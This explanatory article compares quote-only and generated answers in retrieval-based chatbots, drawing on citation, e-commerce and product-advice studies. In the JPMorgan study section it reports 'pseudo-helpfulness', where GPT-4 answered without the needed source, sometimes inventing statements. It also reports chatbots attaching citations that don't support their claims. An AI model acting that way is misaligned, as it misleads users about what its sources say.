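If software checked the quotations, none of these systems could show a reader an invented sentence, but all of them often selected the wrong text. The classifier missed more than half of the words it should have quoted. It abstained on 60 chunks although only 53 were irrelevant, so it must have skipped at least seven that contained an answer. Mistral Small abstained on only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant chunks.

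One query asked for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection research. Downsampling means discarding some examples so that one category doesn't dominate. A retrieved chunk gave many statistics about such a dataset but didn't mention downsampling. The classifier correctly abstained, while four other systems quoted material such as tables of dataset sizes. A shop's chatbot could make the same mistake by answering a question about hours of playback with the battery's capacity in milliampere-hours.

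F1 counts words and penalizes a quotation that is a little too long or too short, so a score of 53.6% does not mean that 46% of the answers were wrong. The marking was also subjective. For one query about parsing algorithms, the annotators reduced a 4,700-character passage to one 92-character sentence but kept 76% of a passage from another paper. Recski and colleagues marked the text themselves and say that the difficulty of the task limited how well they could measure agreement between annotators. With only 20 queries, a five-point gap between two systems could easily be due to chance.

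Selecting a return period from a shop's policy should be much easier than finding the key sentence in a paper on parsing. But a shop has many pages that differ by only one digit in a model number, and this benchmark doesn't test that difficulty.

### Quotations beside generated sentences

Some tools keep the generated answer and attach exact source text to it. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes an early pattern for such tools that Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting. Software copies the quotations from the documents, so the model cannot alter them.

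Anthropic's *Citations* explains how the company's Claude models cite source text. The software splits each document into sentences, and the model can point to one or more of them as it writes an answer. The software then fetches the text of those sentences and returns it with the generated claim. Because the model supplies a pointer instead of typing the quotation, Anthropic can guarantee that every citation points to a valid place in the documents. It does not guarantee that every statement has a citation. Developers who use the tool to extract data fields must check that each field has a value and at least one citation.

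A valid pointer can also lead to a sentence that doesn't support the claim. A model could write "45 hours with noise cancelling on" and attach the data sheet's line to it. A shopper who read both would notice the contradiction, which would be harder to find from a bare link to a long page.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, define quoted generation, a form closer to strict quotation. The answer consists mostly of word-for-word quotations in quotation marks, with a few unquoted words to make it readable. They had GPT-4 write each answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest unquoted words. In the versions they kept, 82% of the words were inside quotation marks. The remaining 18% could still include an unsupported "because" or "so".

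Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how well attached quotations support generated claims. They tested fourteen models on 222 questions that a language model had created from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received relevant sections of the guidelines and had to answer in short prose, with a verbatim quotation after every clinical claim. A program compared the quotations with the guidelines, and a language model then judged whether they fully supported the claims. Its judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators, who had also co-written the paper.

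| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 attached a matching quotation to almost every claim, but barely a third of its claims had full support. Most of the others fell short because they included details the quotation didn't cover. In one answer, the model wrote that a patient should take 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and purpose, but not the starting week. Less often, a model strengthened a recommendation, applied it to a wider group of patients or turned an association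 into a cause.

When the researchers searched the same sections for the missing evidence, they found enough to support 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims (last column). The model had therefore mostly relied on its sources but quoted too little of them. Long sentences explain part of its low score, but it scored below GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. Telling the models that quotations must support every point of a sentence improved most models' results but did not close the gap.

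A quotation that supports only part of a generated sentence can mislead a shopper because it makes the whole sentence look verified. A chatbot might write "They last 30 hours with noise cancelling on and recharge in ten minutes" and attach a quotation that gives only the battery life. The shopper can quickly confirm the 30 hours, but the quotation doesn't support the ten-minute recharge. A quote-only answer can't add a claim in this way because it contains no generated sentences.

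### What the substring guarantee covers

A quote-only answer guarantees only that its words appear in the source. *Build Hallucination-Free RAG with Verbatim* promises "zero hallucinations", which is true only if a hallucination means wording that isn't in the documents. A chatbot can still repeat a false specification by quoting it exactly, and a seller can publish one deliberately.

The guarantee covers only the software's stored copy of the source, which may be out of date or contain errors from file conversion. In *ACL-Verbatim*, the program that turned PDF files into text replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders. Product data sheets often give specifications in tables and drawings. If a conversion program moved a number into the wrong column, the chatbot could quote the converted row exactly and still give the shopper the wrong specification.

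A small calculation shows how much exact wording can contribute. Suppose a RAG chatbot answers a question correctly only if its source is true, it retrieves the right document, it picks the right span and it words the answer faithfully. With invented probabilities, and assuming that the four are independent:

0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.796

The chatbot is right 79.6% of the time. Quotation raises only the last number to 1:

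0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.829

Quoting raises accuracy to 82.9%, removing about one error in six. With generated wording, accuracy would rise to 88.5% if the system always found the right document, and to 83.8% if it always picked the right span.

The benefit of quotation depends heavily on how often the model words its answers faithfully. The 0.96 is in line with the 4.38% hallucination rate of the e-commerce question-answering system described earlier, though that rate does not isolate errors of wording. With a weaker model that words only 80% of its answers faithfully, the first calculation gives 66.3%, and quotation would add more than 16 percentage points.

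Quotation may also make it harder to select the right text. A model that composes its answer can take the battery life from one sentence and the condition from another, whereas a quote-only system needs one or more spans that make sense as they stand. In this example, quotation improves accuracy only if the system picks the right span more than 91.2% of the time (0.95 × 0.96). At 90%, accuracy would be 78.6%, slightly lower than with the generated answer. VerbatimRAG's developers suggest quotation for factual questions and ordinary RAG for questions that require combining several passages.

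The four probabilities are unlikely to be independent. An obscure import probably has worse pages than a best-seller, and a search engine probably finds them less often, so the errors would cluster on the same products. Multiplying the averages would then understate how often everything goes right, and the result would not show how unreliable the answers about obscure products are.

Abstaining can improve accuracy more than exact wording does. Suppose the quote-only system receives 1,000 questions and retrieves the wrong document for 100 of them. It detects the error and abstains on 50 of those, but it also abstains by mistake on 45 of the other 900. Of the 905 answers it shows, about 788 (87.1%) are correct. Without abstention, it would have given 829 correct answers and 171 wrong ones. Abstaining therefore removes 54 wrong answers but also 41 correct ones, which is worthwhile for questions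 about mains voltage but perhaps not for questions about colour.

### Exact words, wrong impression

A quotation that leaves out a condition misleads just as much as a generated answer that does the same. Suppose an official document says that a pair of headphones runs for "up to 45 hours" with noise cancelling off. An answer that quotes only "up to 45 hours" passes the strictest substring check and links to a document containing those exact words, but it still misleads an air passenger who plans to use noise cancelling.

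No quotation can include all of its context, so a system needs a way to decide what it can omit. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, a 2025 paper on fact-checking, proposes that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. By this standard, leaving out "with noise cancelling off" is a serious omission for the air passenger but harmless for someone who never uses noise cancelling. The same quotation can therefore answer one shopper well and mislead another, and a substring check cannot distinguish the two cases.

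Joining several quotations creates further problems. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 news summaries that 16 older systems had assembled from exact sentences or parts of sentences. Human annotators found at least one of five types of problem in 30% of them. One summary of an article about Mount Everest placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". In the article, the climbers had died trying to reach the summit, and the clean-up was a separate expedition.

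Most of the problems were less serious than that. The most common, in 15.4% of the summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with no clear reference. A further 10.7% contained a sentence that depended on missing text, such as one beginning with "But". Only 3.9% had a pronoun or similar phrase that pointed to the wrong thing, and 1.1% had a false connection like the one about the climbers. These systems condensed whole articles and are now out of date, so readers can infer little from the 30% about a chatbot that answers a question about one product with one sentence.

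Zhang, Wan and Bansal point out that extracting a sentence cannot put a wrong name or verb into it, so the errors they studied come from how extracted pieces of text are combined. A chatbot comparing two pairs of headphones might quote "The HX-4400 comes with a hard case" and then, from the page for the newer HX-4410, "It lasts up to 30 hours". Together, the sentences attribute the HX-4410's battery life to the HX-4400. A table with one column per product, or a label with the product's name above each quotation, would prevent this.

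More recent selectors still leave out text that people consider necessary. In *ACL-Verbatim*, the classifier with the best F1 score quoted only 36% of the spans people had marked in full. The researchers also tested Mistral Small with two sets of instructions. When they told it to select complete supporting passages, including any sentences that introduced the topic, the share of spans it quoted in full rose from 18% to 49%. Precision fell from 40% to 34% because the longer quotations included more irrelevant text. A shop that cares about including conditions should probably accept the lower precision.

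### What a shopper can see at a glance

Supporters of quotation can reply that the errors it leaves are easy to see and correct. Worledge and colleagues argue that a reader of an exact quotation only needs to check that it isn't out of context. With a paraphrase, the reader also has to compare the rewritten sentence with the original. In their experiments, checking took longer the further an answer moved from its sources' wording, up to three times as long.

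A shopper who asks a quote-only chatbot about battery life and gets a sentence about Bluetooth can see immediately that the chatbot has failed, and can rephrase the question or open the data sheet. A generated answer from the same page might have included a plausible number of hours, with nothing to show that the page didn't contain one.

A wrong quotation is harder to notice when it looks like an answer. "Up to 45 hours" fits the passenger's question, and nothing on the screen suggests that half of the line is missing. A battery life from last year's HX-4400 looks just as plausible as one from the HX-4410. The shopper has to open the source to notice either error, but may not do so. Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot even though its reply linked to the correct policy.

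The interface can make some of these errors visible without a click. If it shows the whole sentence, the passenger sees both battery figures and the condition for each. If it shows the product's full name above the quotation, an attentive shopper may notice the wrong model number, and the date of the stored copy shows that a price is three weeks old. Software can add the full sentence, name and date without using a model to generate text. A condition in a footnote or on another page of the policy will still be missing unless the system also selects it.

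## Experiments that compare quoted and generated answers

In 2024, Worledge and colleagues measured how easily answers could be checked and how well they dealt with the question, using answers that ranged from raw source passages to free writing. Their systems date from the time of GPT-4, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The trade-offs between the kinds of answer are more likely to have lasted.

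They also surveyed 200 people, split evenly across four generations, about where they would look things up. Those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, such as a medical problem or a tax return, and chatbots for lower-stakes research, such as a game of trivia or explaining science to a child. Respondents valued search engines for reliability, the variety of sources and knowing where an answer came from, and chatbots for convenience and personalized answers. The reported preferences exclude everyone who chose a hybrid such as Perplexity or Gemini, the option on the list most like today's shopping chatbots.

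### Five points between quotation and free writing

Worledge and colleagues call the range the extractive-abstractive spectrum. They define five points on it by how a sentence, u, relates to the quotations cited beside it, Q. Q ⇒ u means that the sentence follows from the quotations, and Q ⇔ u means that the two convey the same information. The examples below use the headphones' data sheet.

| Point | Relation | Example |
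|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u is the quotation | The passage from the data sheet, as it stands |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, with every quotation inside u | The battery lasts "up to 45 hours with noise cancelling off, 30 hours with it on" |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | You get up to 45 hours without noise cancelling and 30 hours with it |
| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | With noise cancelling on, the battery lasts 30 hours |
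| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u, but u may contain others | With noise cancelling on, the battery lasts 30 hours, and it charges quickly |

A strict quote-only answer belongs at the extractive end, or at the quoted point if people wrote the linking words. An entailed answer can't add anything to the source, but it can leave out a condition such as "with noise cancelling off".

### What the annotators found

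The researchers built five systems, one for each point, and gave them all the same source material for each question. GPT-4 wrote the quoted answer, then rewrote it as a paraphrase, as a shorter entailed answer and as an abstractive answer with extra information. In a sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources and a Google tool looked for citations afterwards. The seventh system was Google's Gemini. The researchers collected its answers in August and September 2024, using its "Double-check response" feature.

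The 480 questions came from four sets: real Google searches, searches with "Explain to a third-grader" added in front, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and consumers' medical questions. Thirty-one annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They were also timed as they judged whether the citations supported each sentence. To allow for fast and slow readers, the researchers divided each time by that annotator's average time for quoted sentences.

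Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% as answers moved from quoted passages towards free generation. On a scale from 1 to 3, a 200% rise would take a score from the lowest value to the highest, so the percentage presumably comes from rescaled scores. The extractive system was also a weak baseline, because it showed passages of about 1,000 characters that contained much irrelevant text. A shop's chatbot could show a single line from a data sheet instead.

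Citation coverage, the share of sentences fully supported by the sources they cite, fell by as much as 50% over the same range. The first four coverage figures in the table are calculated from the paper's counts of unsupported sentences, and the last two are averages the researchers reported.

| System | Average length in words | Citation coverage | Most common reason for missing support |
|---|---|---|---|
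| Quoted | 57 | 90% | No citation |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | Citation supports only part of the sentence |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% | Citation supports only part of the sentence |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | Citation supports only part of the sentence |
| GPT-4 with citations added afterwards | 34 | 43.4% | No citation |
| Gemini | 48 | 15.0% | No citation |

Coverage fell by only about five percentage points from quoted to entailed answers. It fell steeply for the two systems whose citations did not necessarily come from the material used to write the answer. Those systems tended to pick sources that shared keywords with a sentence but did not support it. A chatbot can therefore avoid much of the loss by choosing its quotations before it writes.

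Readers can easily see when a sentence has no citation, but they can't immediately tell when a citation supports only part of the sentence. In the paper, citations only partly supported about 2.5% of the sentences in quoted answers, compared with about 10% in entailed answers.

Exact quotations occasionally misled. Among 1,383 citations in quoted answers, the researchers confirmed three failures, all quotations taken out of context. One answer quoted a statement about property rights in India from a quiz page, which had listed it only as an option for readers to assess. The same error could occur with a shop's page if an answer quoted a customer's comment without the seller's correction in the next line.

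Sentences from the system that added citations afterwards took longest to check, up to three times as long as quoted sentences. Paraphrasing alone added over 40% to checking time, although a paraphrase contains the same information as the quotation. The increase remained when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences, so errors did not account for all of the extra time. The advantage of quotation is less clear for whole answers, because an entailed answer has far fewer words to check. Checking one took about as long as checking a quoted answer, or longer, and those results were noisier.

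These measurements do not show whether the answers were true. The annotators rated how useful an answer seemed, and many lacked the knowledge to notice a false one, so a fluent answer with an invented battery life could have received the highest usefulness rating. The researchers also assumed that the retrieved sources were trustworthy, and they did not test whether citations help readers catch hallucinations.

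None of the four question sets was about shopping. Worledge and colleagues mention gift shopping only as an example of low-stakes brainstorming, for which they recommend free generation. They recommend extractive or quoted answers when errors would have serious consequences and the information already exists in a presentable form. By that reasoning, a chatbot could suggest headphones as a present in its own words and then quote the returns policy.

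### Questions that need two facts combined

One question in the study asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four exact quotations, which described one director as Argentine and the other as British. The paraphrased answer reworded these quotations. Neither answer stated the conclusion, but the entailed answer began with "No".

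Suppose a shopper asks whether the HX-4410 or last year's HX-4400 lasts longer with noise cancelling on, and the data sheets give 30 hours for the HX-4410 and 40 hours for the HX-4400. A quoted answer would show the two figures, and an entailed answer would be "The HX-4400 lasts ten hours longer". No source contains that sentence, but it follows from the two figures.

For this comparison, a table with the two quotations side by side would serve most shoppers as well as a generated answer, and ordinary software could do the subtraction. Seeing the original wording also helps if the manufacturer measured one battery at half volume and the other at full volume, because the ten-hour difference would then not be a fair comparison and a generated conclusion might not mention the problem. Quotation is much less convenient when the shopper has six requirements and twenty candidate products.

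On questions combining several facts, 40 of 153 sampled quoted answers fell short of the top mark for usefulness. About half of those 40 gave the facts without the conclusion, which is roughly one in seven of all the quoted answers to such questions. Excessive length was an even more common complaint. Across all four sets, about three-quarters of the sampled quoted answers received the top mark. When a quoted answer did not, the entailed version received it about 90% of the time.

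### Early experiments with product questions

Research on product questions shows that generated answers have improved considerably. *Investigating the Generative Approach for Question Answering in E-Commerce* (Roy, Balapanuru and colleagues, 2022) tested two models from 2020, OAAG and CHIME, on questions from Amazon's home and sports categories. For each question, software found the ten most relevant snippets from customer reviews, and the model used them to write an answer.

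The researchers then replaced those snippets with random ones from reviews of other products. If the models had relied on the reviews, their answers should have become much worse. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with one written by a customer. In the sports category, OAAG's score fell only from 15.0 to 14.3, and CHIME's from 18.5 to 18.1. Both models had apparently learned what answers to product questions usually sound like, largely regardless of the product.

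The researchers checked 400 of OAAG's answers to numerical questions by hand and found two correct. They checked 100 of CHIME's and found none correct. When one shopper asked how wide an item was at the base, a customer answered about 3 inches and CHIME answered about 12.

That wrong answer still had a fairly high ROUGE score, because it shared most of its ordinary words with the correct one. People checked 100 answers from each model with scores above 20 and found 54 of OAAG's and 56 of CHIME's wrong. ROUGE counts shared words, so a wrong number barely lowers the score, even though the number may be the only part of the answer the shopper needs.

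OAAG and CHIME are older systems, so their error rates do not apply to current chatbots. Their failure explains why developers at the time were eager to keep a model's wording close to its sources.

### Combining the two in a car

CarExpert, BMW's voice assistant for questions about the car, produced an extracted answer and a generated one, then chose between them. It first retrieved three paragraphs from material such as owners' manuals (Rony, Süß and colleagues, *CarExpert*, 2023). A reader model copied an answer from these paragraphs word for word, and GPT-3.5 wrote another of at most two sentences, with instructions to stay as close to the text as possible.

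A component called the answer moderator then picked one. The researchers tried two rules for it. One chose the answer closest in meaning to the driver's question. The other used an extraction score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the retrieved paragraphs:

extraction score = average over the paragraphs of [1 − edit distance / length of the longer text]

The edit distance is the weighted number of changes needed to turn the answer into the paragraph, so copied text gets a higher extraction score than rewritten text. Choosing by extraction score was correct 87% of the time, compared with 82% for choosing by similarity to the question. This result supports choosing between two candidates by their closeness to the source, but it does not measure what share of CarExpert's answers were true.

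Extraction was difficult even in this narrow field. A small model trained on car documents reached an F1 of 60%, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5, but its span matched the expected one exactly in only 21% of cases. A longer or shorter span can still answer the question, a caveat that also applies to the *ACL-Verbatim* scores.

The researchers' examples show that access to the manual improves answers. Asked how to mount a child seat, GPT-3.5 on its own gave general advice for any car. With paragraphs retrieved from the manual, it gave the right kind of instructions but padded them. CarExpert gave five steps suited to the car. GPT-3.5 wrote the text in all three cases, so most of the improvement came from better sources and instructions, and less from extraction.

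### When the right document is missing

Zhao, Bhathena and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase (2024) compared extraction with generation more directly in *Optimizing LLM Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Pipelines in the Financial Domain*. They used 800 questions about the bank's public web pages and 800 about its internal policy guides. Human reviewers had marked the passages that answered them. A trained model, RoBERTa, could only extract a span of text, while six language models wrote their answers. The researchers combined the six models with 15 retrieval conditions, nine sets of instructions and the two sets of questions, for a total of 1,620 experiments.

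The language models beat RoBERTa by a large margin on an F1 score that compared the words in their answers with the marked passages. That measure should have favoured a system that copies. But the language models were also much larger than RoBERTa, which is a small, older model, so the result doesn't establish that writing an answer is better than quoting one.

When instructed to quote directly from the documents, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 took more than 90% of their sentences straight from the source. Requiring quotations had no clear effect on answer quality, so a capable model could quote with little loss of quality, at least on policy questions whose answers already existed as passages. The smaller Llama 2 base models also quoted a lot, but they copied line after line whether or not it was relevant.

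Retrieval mattered more. The researchers varied whether the right passage was present, how many passages the model received (3, 5 or 20) and where the right one appeared in the list. When the right passage was guaranteed to be included, extra passages tended to lower answer quality, and putting the right one first worked better than putting it last. Without that guarantee, more passages helped because they were more likely to include the right one.

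When the right passage was missing, even GPT-4 sometimes answered anyway, which Zhao and colleagues call pseudo-helpfulness. These answers ranged from invented statements to accurate information that did not address the question. Quotation prevents the invented statements, but a quoted passage can still fail to address the question.

In a study by Worledge and colleagues, systems responded better to the same difficulty, by declining to answer. When the sources were certain to contain the answer, the five systems built from quotations abstained on none of 300 questions. With pages from a web search, they abstained on 44 of 300, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the search had failed to find an answer. A shop that wants fewer abstentions should therefore check its search and product data first.

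### Error rates by type of shopping question

The Indian retailer Flipkart has published the most relevant rates for shoppers, in *Contextually Aware E-Commerce Product Question Answering using RAG*. Its assistant composes answers from specifications, reviews and shop records, and more than 5 million people use it each month. In the table, coverage is the share of questions that the retrieved text could at least partly answer. The hallucination rate is a share of all questions, including those the assistant declined to answer.

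| Type of question | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Product exchange | 79.4% | 6.89% |
| Product variant | 77.6% | 4.38% |
| Size and fit | 35.2% | 3.42% |
| Payment options | 95.9% | 3.36% |
| Delivery time | 92.4% | 3.11% |
| Offers and discounts | 90.85% | 2.90% |
| Return policy | 84.0% | 2.72% |
| Stock | 51.4% | 2.50% |
| Warranty | 90.0% | 2.00% |
| Specification | 86.4% | 1.93% |
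| Checkout | 85.9% | 1.32% |

About one in 52 questions about product specifications got a wrong or unsupported answer, compared with one in 15 questions about exchanging a product. Exchange questions may be harder because several conditions can apply at once, though the researchers do not give a cause.

When it could answer "I don't know", the assistant had a low hallucination rate on questions about stock and about size and fit, even though the retrieved text often lacked the answer. A model that writes every sentence can therefore avoid inventing facts when information is missing.

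Quotation could remove only the share of these errors caused by wording, and that share may be small. Before the assistant answers, a model has to extract the product's name from the conversation. The model was correct 90% of the time, missed an existing name in 6.39% of cases and invented one in 0.75%. A later search corrects some of these mistakes, but any that remain could lead the assistant to use the wrong product's data.

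These figures come from a company's test of its own system, and GPT-4 did much of the grading, with instructions the researchers adjusted so that its grades would match human judgements. The experiment did not compare the system with a quote-only version. Still, the error rates are far below those of OAAG and CHIME, which weakens any argument for quotation based on the assumption that generated product facts are usually wrong.

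### Newer measurements of citation support

General chatbots face a harder task than a retailer's assistant because they search the whole web. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports how nine public search and research services answered 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were about contested issues, such as alternative energy, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

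The researchers split each answer into statements and had GPT-5 judge which sources supported each one. Two of their eight measures are especially relevant here. The unsupported share is the proportion of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. Citation accuracy is the proportion of citations whose source supports the statement beside it.

| Service | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
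|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

(The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, which conflicts with the results table.)

The highest shares of unsupported statements are hard to believe. An average Perplexity answer had about 30 statements, and the judge classed about seven of them as relevant. If 97.5% of those relevant statements had no support, hardly any answer contained even one that did. But the average answer also had about six citations, of which 58%, or three to four, were accurate. Most of the accurate citations would then have to be attached to statements the judge classed as irrelevant, which would be odd.

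GPT-5's judgements of whether claims were supported also matched human judgements only moderately, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks. The ranking of the services may be informative, but the results don't establish that 97.5% of Perplexity's claims were unsupported, let alone false.

Other measurements differ considerably. A benchmark cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found lower rates when they had 14 models write research reports. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

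In that experiment, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, rose from 2 to 150. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up facts from too many pages. Their scoring rule may have lowered the rates, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation was meant only for the last sentence.

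A claim that its citation doesn't support can also come from a source that the chatbot didn't cite. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They traced a notable share of claims to search results that the chatbots had retrieved but not cited. Claims that matched no search result, and so probably came from the model's memory, were often inaccurate. In both cases, a shopper sees a product fact that the linked page doesn't contain.

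Short answers to ordinary searches seem to match their sources better than long research reports do. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 98,020 claims from Google's generated summaries with the full text of the pages they cited. About 89% of the claims were consistent with those pages. The cited pages contradicted 2.66%, conflicted with one another on 1.39%, and did not mention the other 6.98%.

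On climate topics, the problem rate was 48%, mostly because of questions about the weather. Google took the temperatures and wind speeds from structured weather feeds, but the summaries cited ordinary web pages. A chatbot that copied a price exactly from a product feed would fail the same test if it cited a review that didn't mention the price.

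## Benchmarks of shopping advice

A chatbot can get every product fact right and still recommend an unsuitable product. According to *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026), good advice must also meet the shopper's firm requirements and balance their preferences defensibly. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test these abilities together, so researchers can estimate how many failures come from misstated facts.

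Hallak and colleagues describe a parent who needs a family car that seats six and costs at most $20,000. The parent would accept an SUV or a minivan and would prefer low running costs. Recommending a five-seat car would be a clear error, but the choice between two suitable minivans may be a matter of taste, so a benchmark can't treat a single car as the only right answer.

### From a request to a recommendation

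Hallak and colleagues divide advice into stages and list 19 ways it can go wrong. The table gives one possible error at each stage of the car example, along with the text a system could quote.

| Stage | Possible error | What a system could quote |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the request | The model overlooks the budget | The parent's own words |
| Assumptions | The model decides that the family drives in snow | Nothing, because the parent didn't say so |
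| Requirements | "SUV or minivan" becomes "SUV only" | The parent's words, though the model must judge which wishes are firm |
| Candidates | The list contains no suitable car | Names and prices from listings, but not which cars to consider |
| Filtering | A five-seat car stays on the list | Seats and prices from data sheets |
| Choice | The model ignores running costs | Fuel economy figures, but not how much they matter to this family |

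A system could apply the substring check to the parent's message as well as to data sheets. If the model had to quote a phrase to support each requirement, software could reject any phrase that the parent never wrote. The check would not detect requirements that the model left out.

A model can also read too much into something the parent did write. Hallak and colleagues give the example of a shopper who mentions harsh winters. That is a good reason to ask about driving in snow, but it doesn't make all-wheel drive a requirement. A model that assumes it does may rule out cars that would suit the family, even though it can quote the remark exactly.

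Filtering needs little judgement once the right data are available. Ordinary software can remove every car with fewer than six seats or a price above $20,000. Finding data for the exact car is harder, because manufacturers often sell one model with different seating layouts, and a used car's price depends on its age and mileage.

Shoppers also leave some requirements unstated. In *EComAgentBench* (June 2026), a test of shopping agents, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 59.1% on tasks with at most one implicit requirement, 44.5% with two and 31.2% with three or more. A higher total number of criteria did not lower accuracy in the same way. The main difficulty was therefore working out what the shopper meant, which an exact copy of a product page does not show.

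### A check of 3,129 car recommendations

Hallak and colleagues tested whether models' recommendations meet stated requirements, using 800 requests for car advice posted on Reddit in early 2019. Of these, 149 specified a transmission or a drivetrain, such as all-wheel drive. Seven models answered each of those 149 three times, giving 3,129 answers. The researchers compared the main recommendation in each answer with American and Canadian government records and manufacturers' specifications.

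| Model | Requirement met | Confirmed conflict | Unresolved or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 0 | 367 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44 | 0 | 403 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 6 | 379 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 57 | 3 | 387 |
| Nemotron 49B | 59 | 3 | 385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 5 | 406 |
| Ministral 14B | 18 | 17 | 412 |
| Total | 356 | 34 | 2,739 |

(The paper's own results table calls the first two models GPT-5 and Claude Opus, and an appendix gives the exact versions.)

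Despite the zeros for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, their advice may still have contained conflicts. The researchers could not confirm that the car met the requirement in 82% of GPT-5.4's answers and 90% of Claude's. Many cars come with a choice of drivetrains, so naming only the car model may not show whether it meets the requirement. The versions on sale also differ between countries, and 75 of the 149 requests did not specify a country. The last column also includes answers in which the chatbot said that the car fell short or corrected itself.

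Finding no conflicts in the answers that the researchers could judge does not rule out errors. If GPT-5.4's 80 judged answers were a random sample, the true conflict rate could still be up to about 3.7%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of finding no conflicts (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). For Claude's 44, the limit would be about 6.6%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the sample was not random and up to three answers came from the same request. The check also ignored price, so a car with the right transmission could have been far over budget.

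Ministral 14B's 17 conflicts are 3.8% of all its answers but 49% of the 35 that the researchers could judge. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the model gives unsuitable advice. The lower one would be correct only if every unresolved answer were acceptable. The higher one may be inflated, because the researchers followed up every suspected conflict but could not establish the facts about most of the other cars.

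A similar check of headphones left fewer answers unresolved. In 44 requests, the shopper specified a wired, wireless or Bluetooth connection. Using manufacturers' information, the researchers confirmed that the recommended headphones met this requirement in 795 of 924 answers. They couldn't determine whether the other 129 did, and they confirmed no conflicts with the requests. Connection type is easier to check than a car's drivetrain because it usually doesn't vary within one product.

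Many of the unresolved cases could have been checked if each car answer had quoted the specification of the exact version. Quotations would also help shoppers. If a manufacturer's data sheet lists "all-wheel drive" for a particular year and version, they can look for that at the dealer's.

### Why forum favourites are a poor answer key

Hallak and colleagues also compared the models' recommendations with products that forum users had named in reply to the same requests. GPT-5.4 recommended one of these products in 24.8% of its answers about cars and 22.6% of its answers about headphones. A recommendation that matched none of them could still be good, since a Honda Odyssey may suit a family just as well as the Toyota Sienna that someone on Reddit suggested.

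The forum lists were also unreliable. In a larger collection of car requests, the highest-ranked name came from a single comment in 82% of cases. In a review of 197 stored names from headphone discussions, 52 were clear endorsements of a specific product and 71 were fragments or other text that did not name a product. In one discussion, a user had endorsed the Sony WH-1000XM2, but the stored list contained only the newer WH-1000XM3, so GPT-5.4 got no credit the three times it chose the XM2.

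Another experiment tested whether models would choose a forum user's suggestion over their own. Six models each recommended cars for 150 requests, three times per request. When a recommendation differed from the forum user's suggestion, the researchers showed the same model both names without saying where they came from and asked it to choose, then asked again with the names in the opposite order. GPT-5.4 chose the forum suggestion both times in 6.5% of these comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 in 4.1% and the other four in 1.9% to 6.4%. For laptops, the rates were 11.0% for GPT-5.4 and 10.2% for Claude.

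These low rates could mean that the models' original advice was good, or that they kept making the same mistake. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, and in about a quarter of the comparisons it chose whichever car was listed first, even when the order was reversed. When a model switched, it sometimes cited priorities the shopper had not stated, so a switch was not necessarily an improvement.

In October 2026, the researchers tested listing and choosing separately by asking GPT-5.4 to list laptops for each request and then pick one. At least one laptop named on the forum appeared on 90.3% of the lists, but GPT-5.4 picked one in 24.9% of the cases where its list included one. For headphones, the figures were 65.3% and 24.0%. If the forum names were the right answers, this would suggest that GPT-5.4 is worse at choosing products than at listing them, but there may have been good reasons to choose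 something else.

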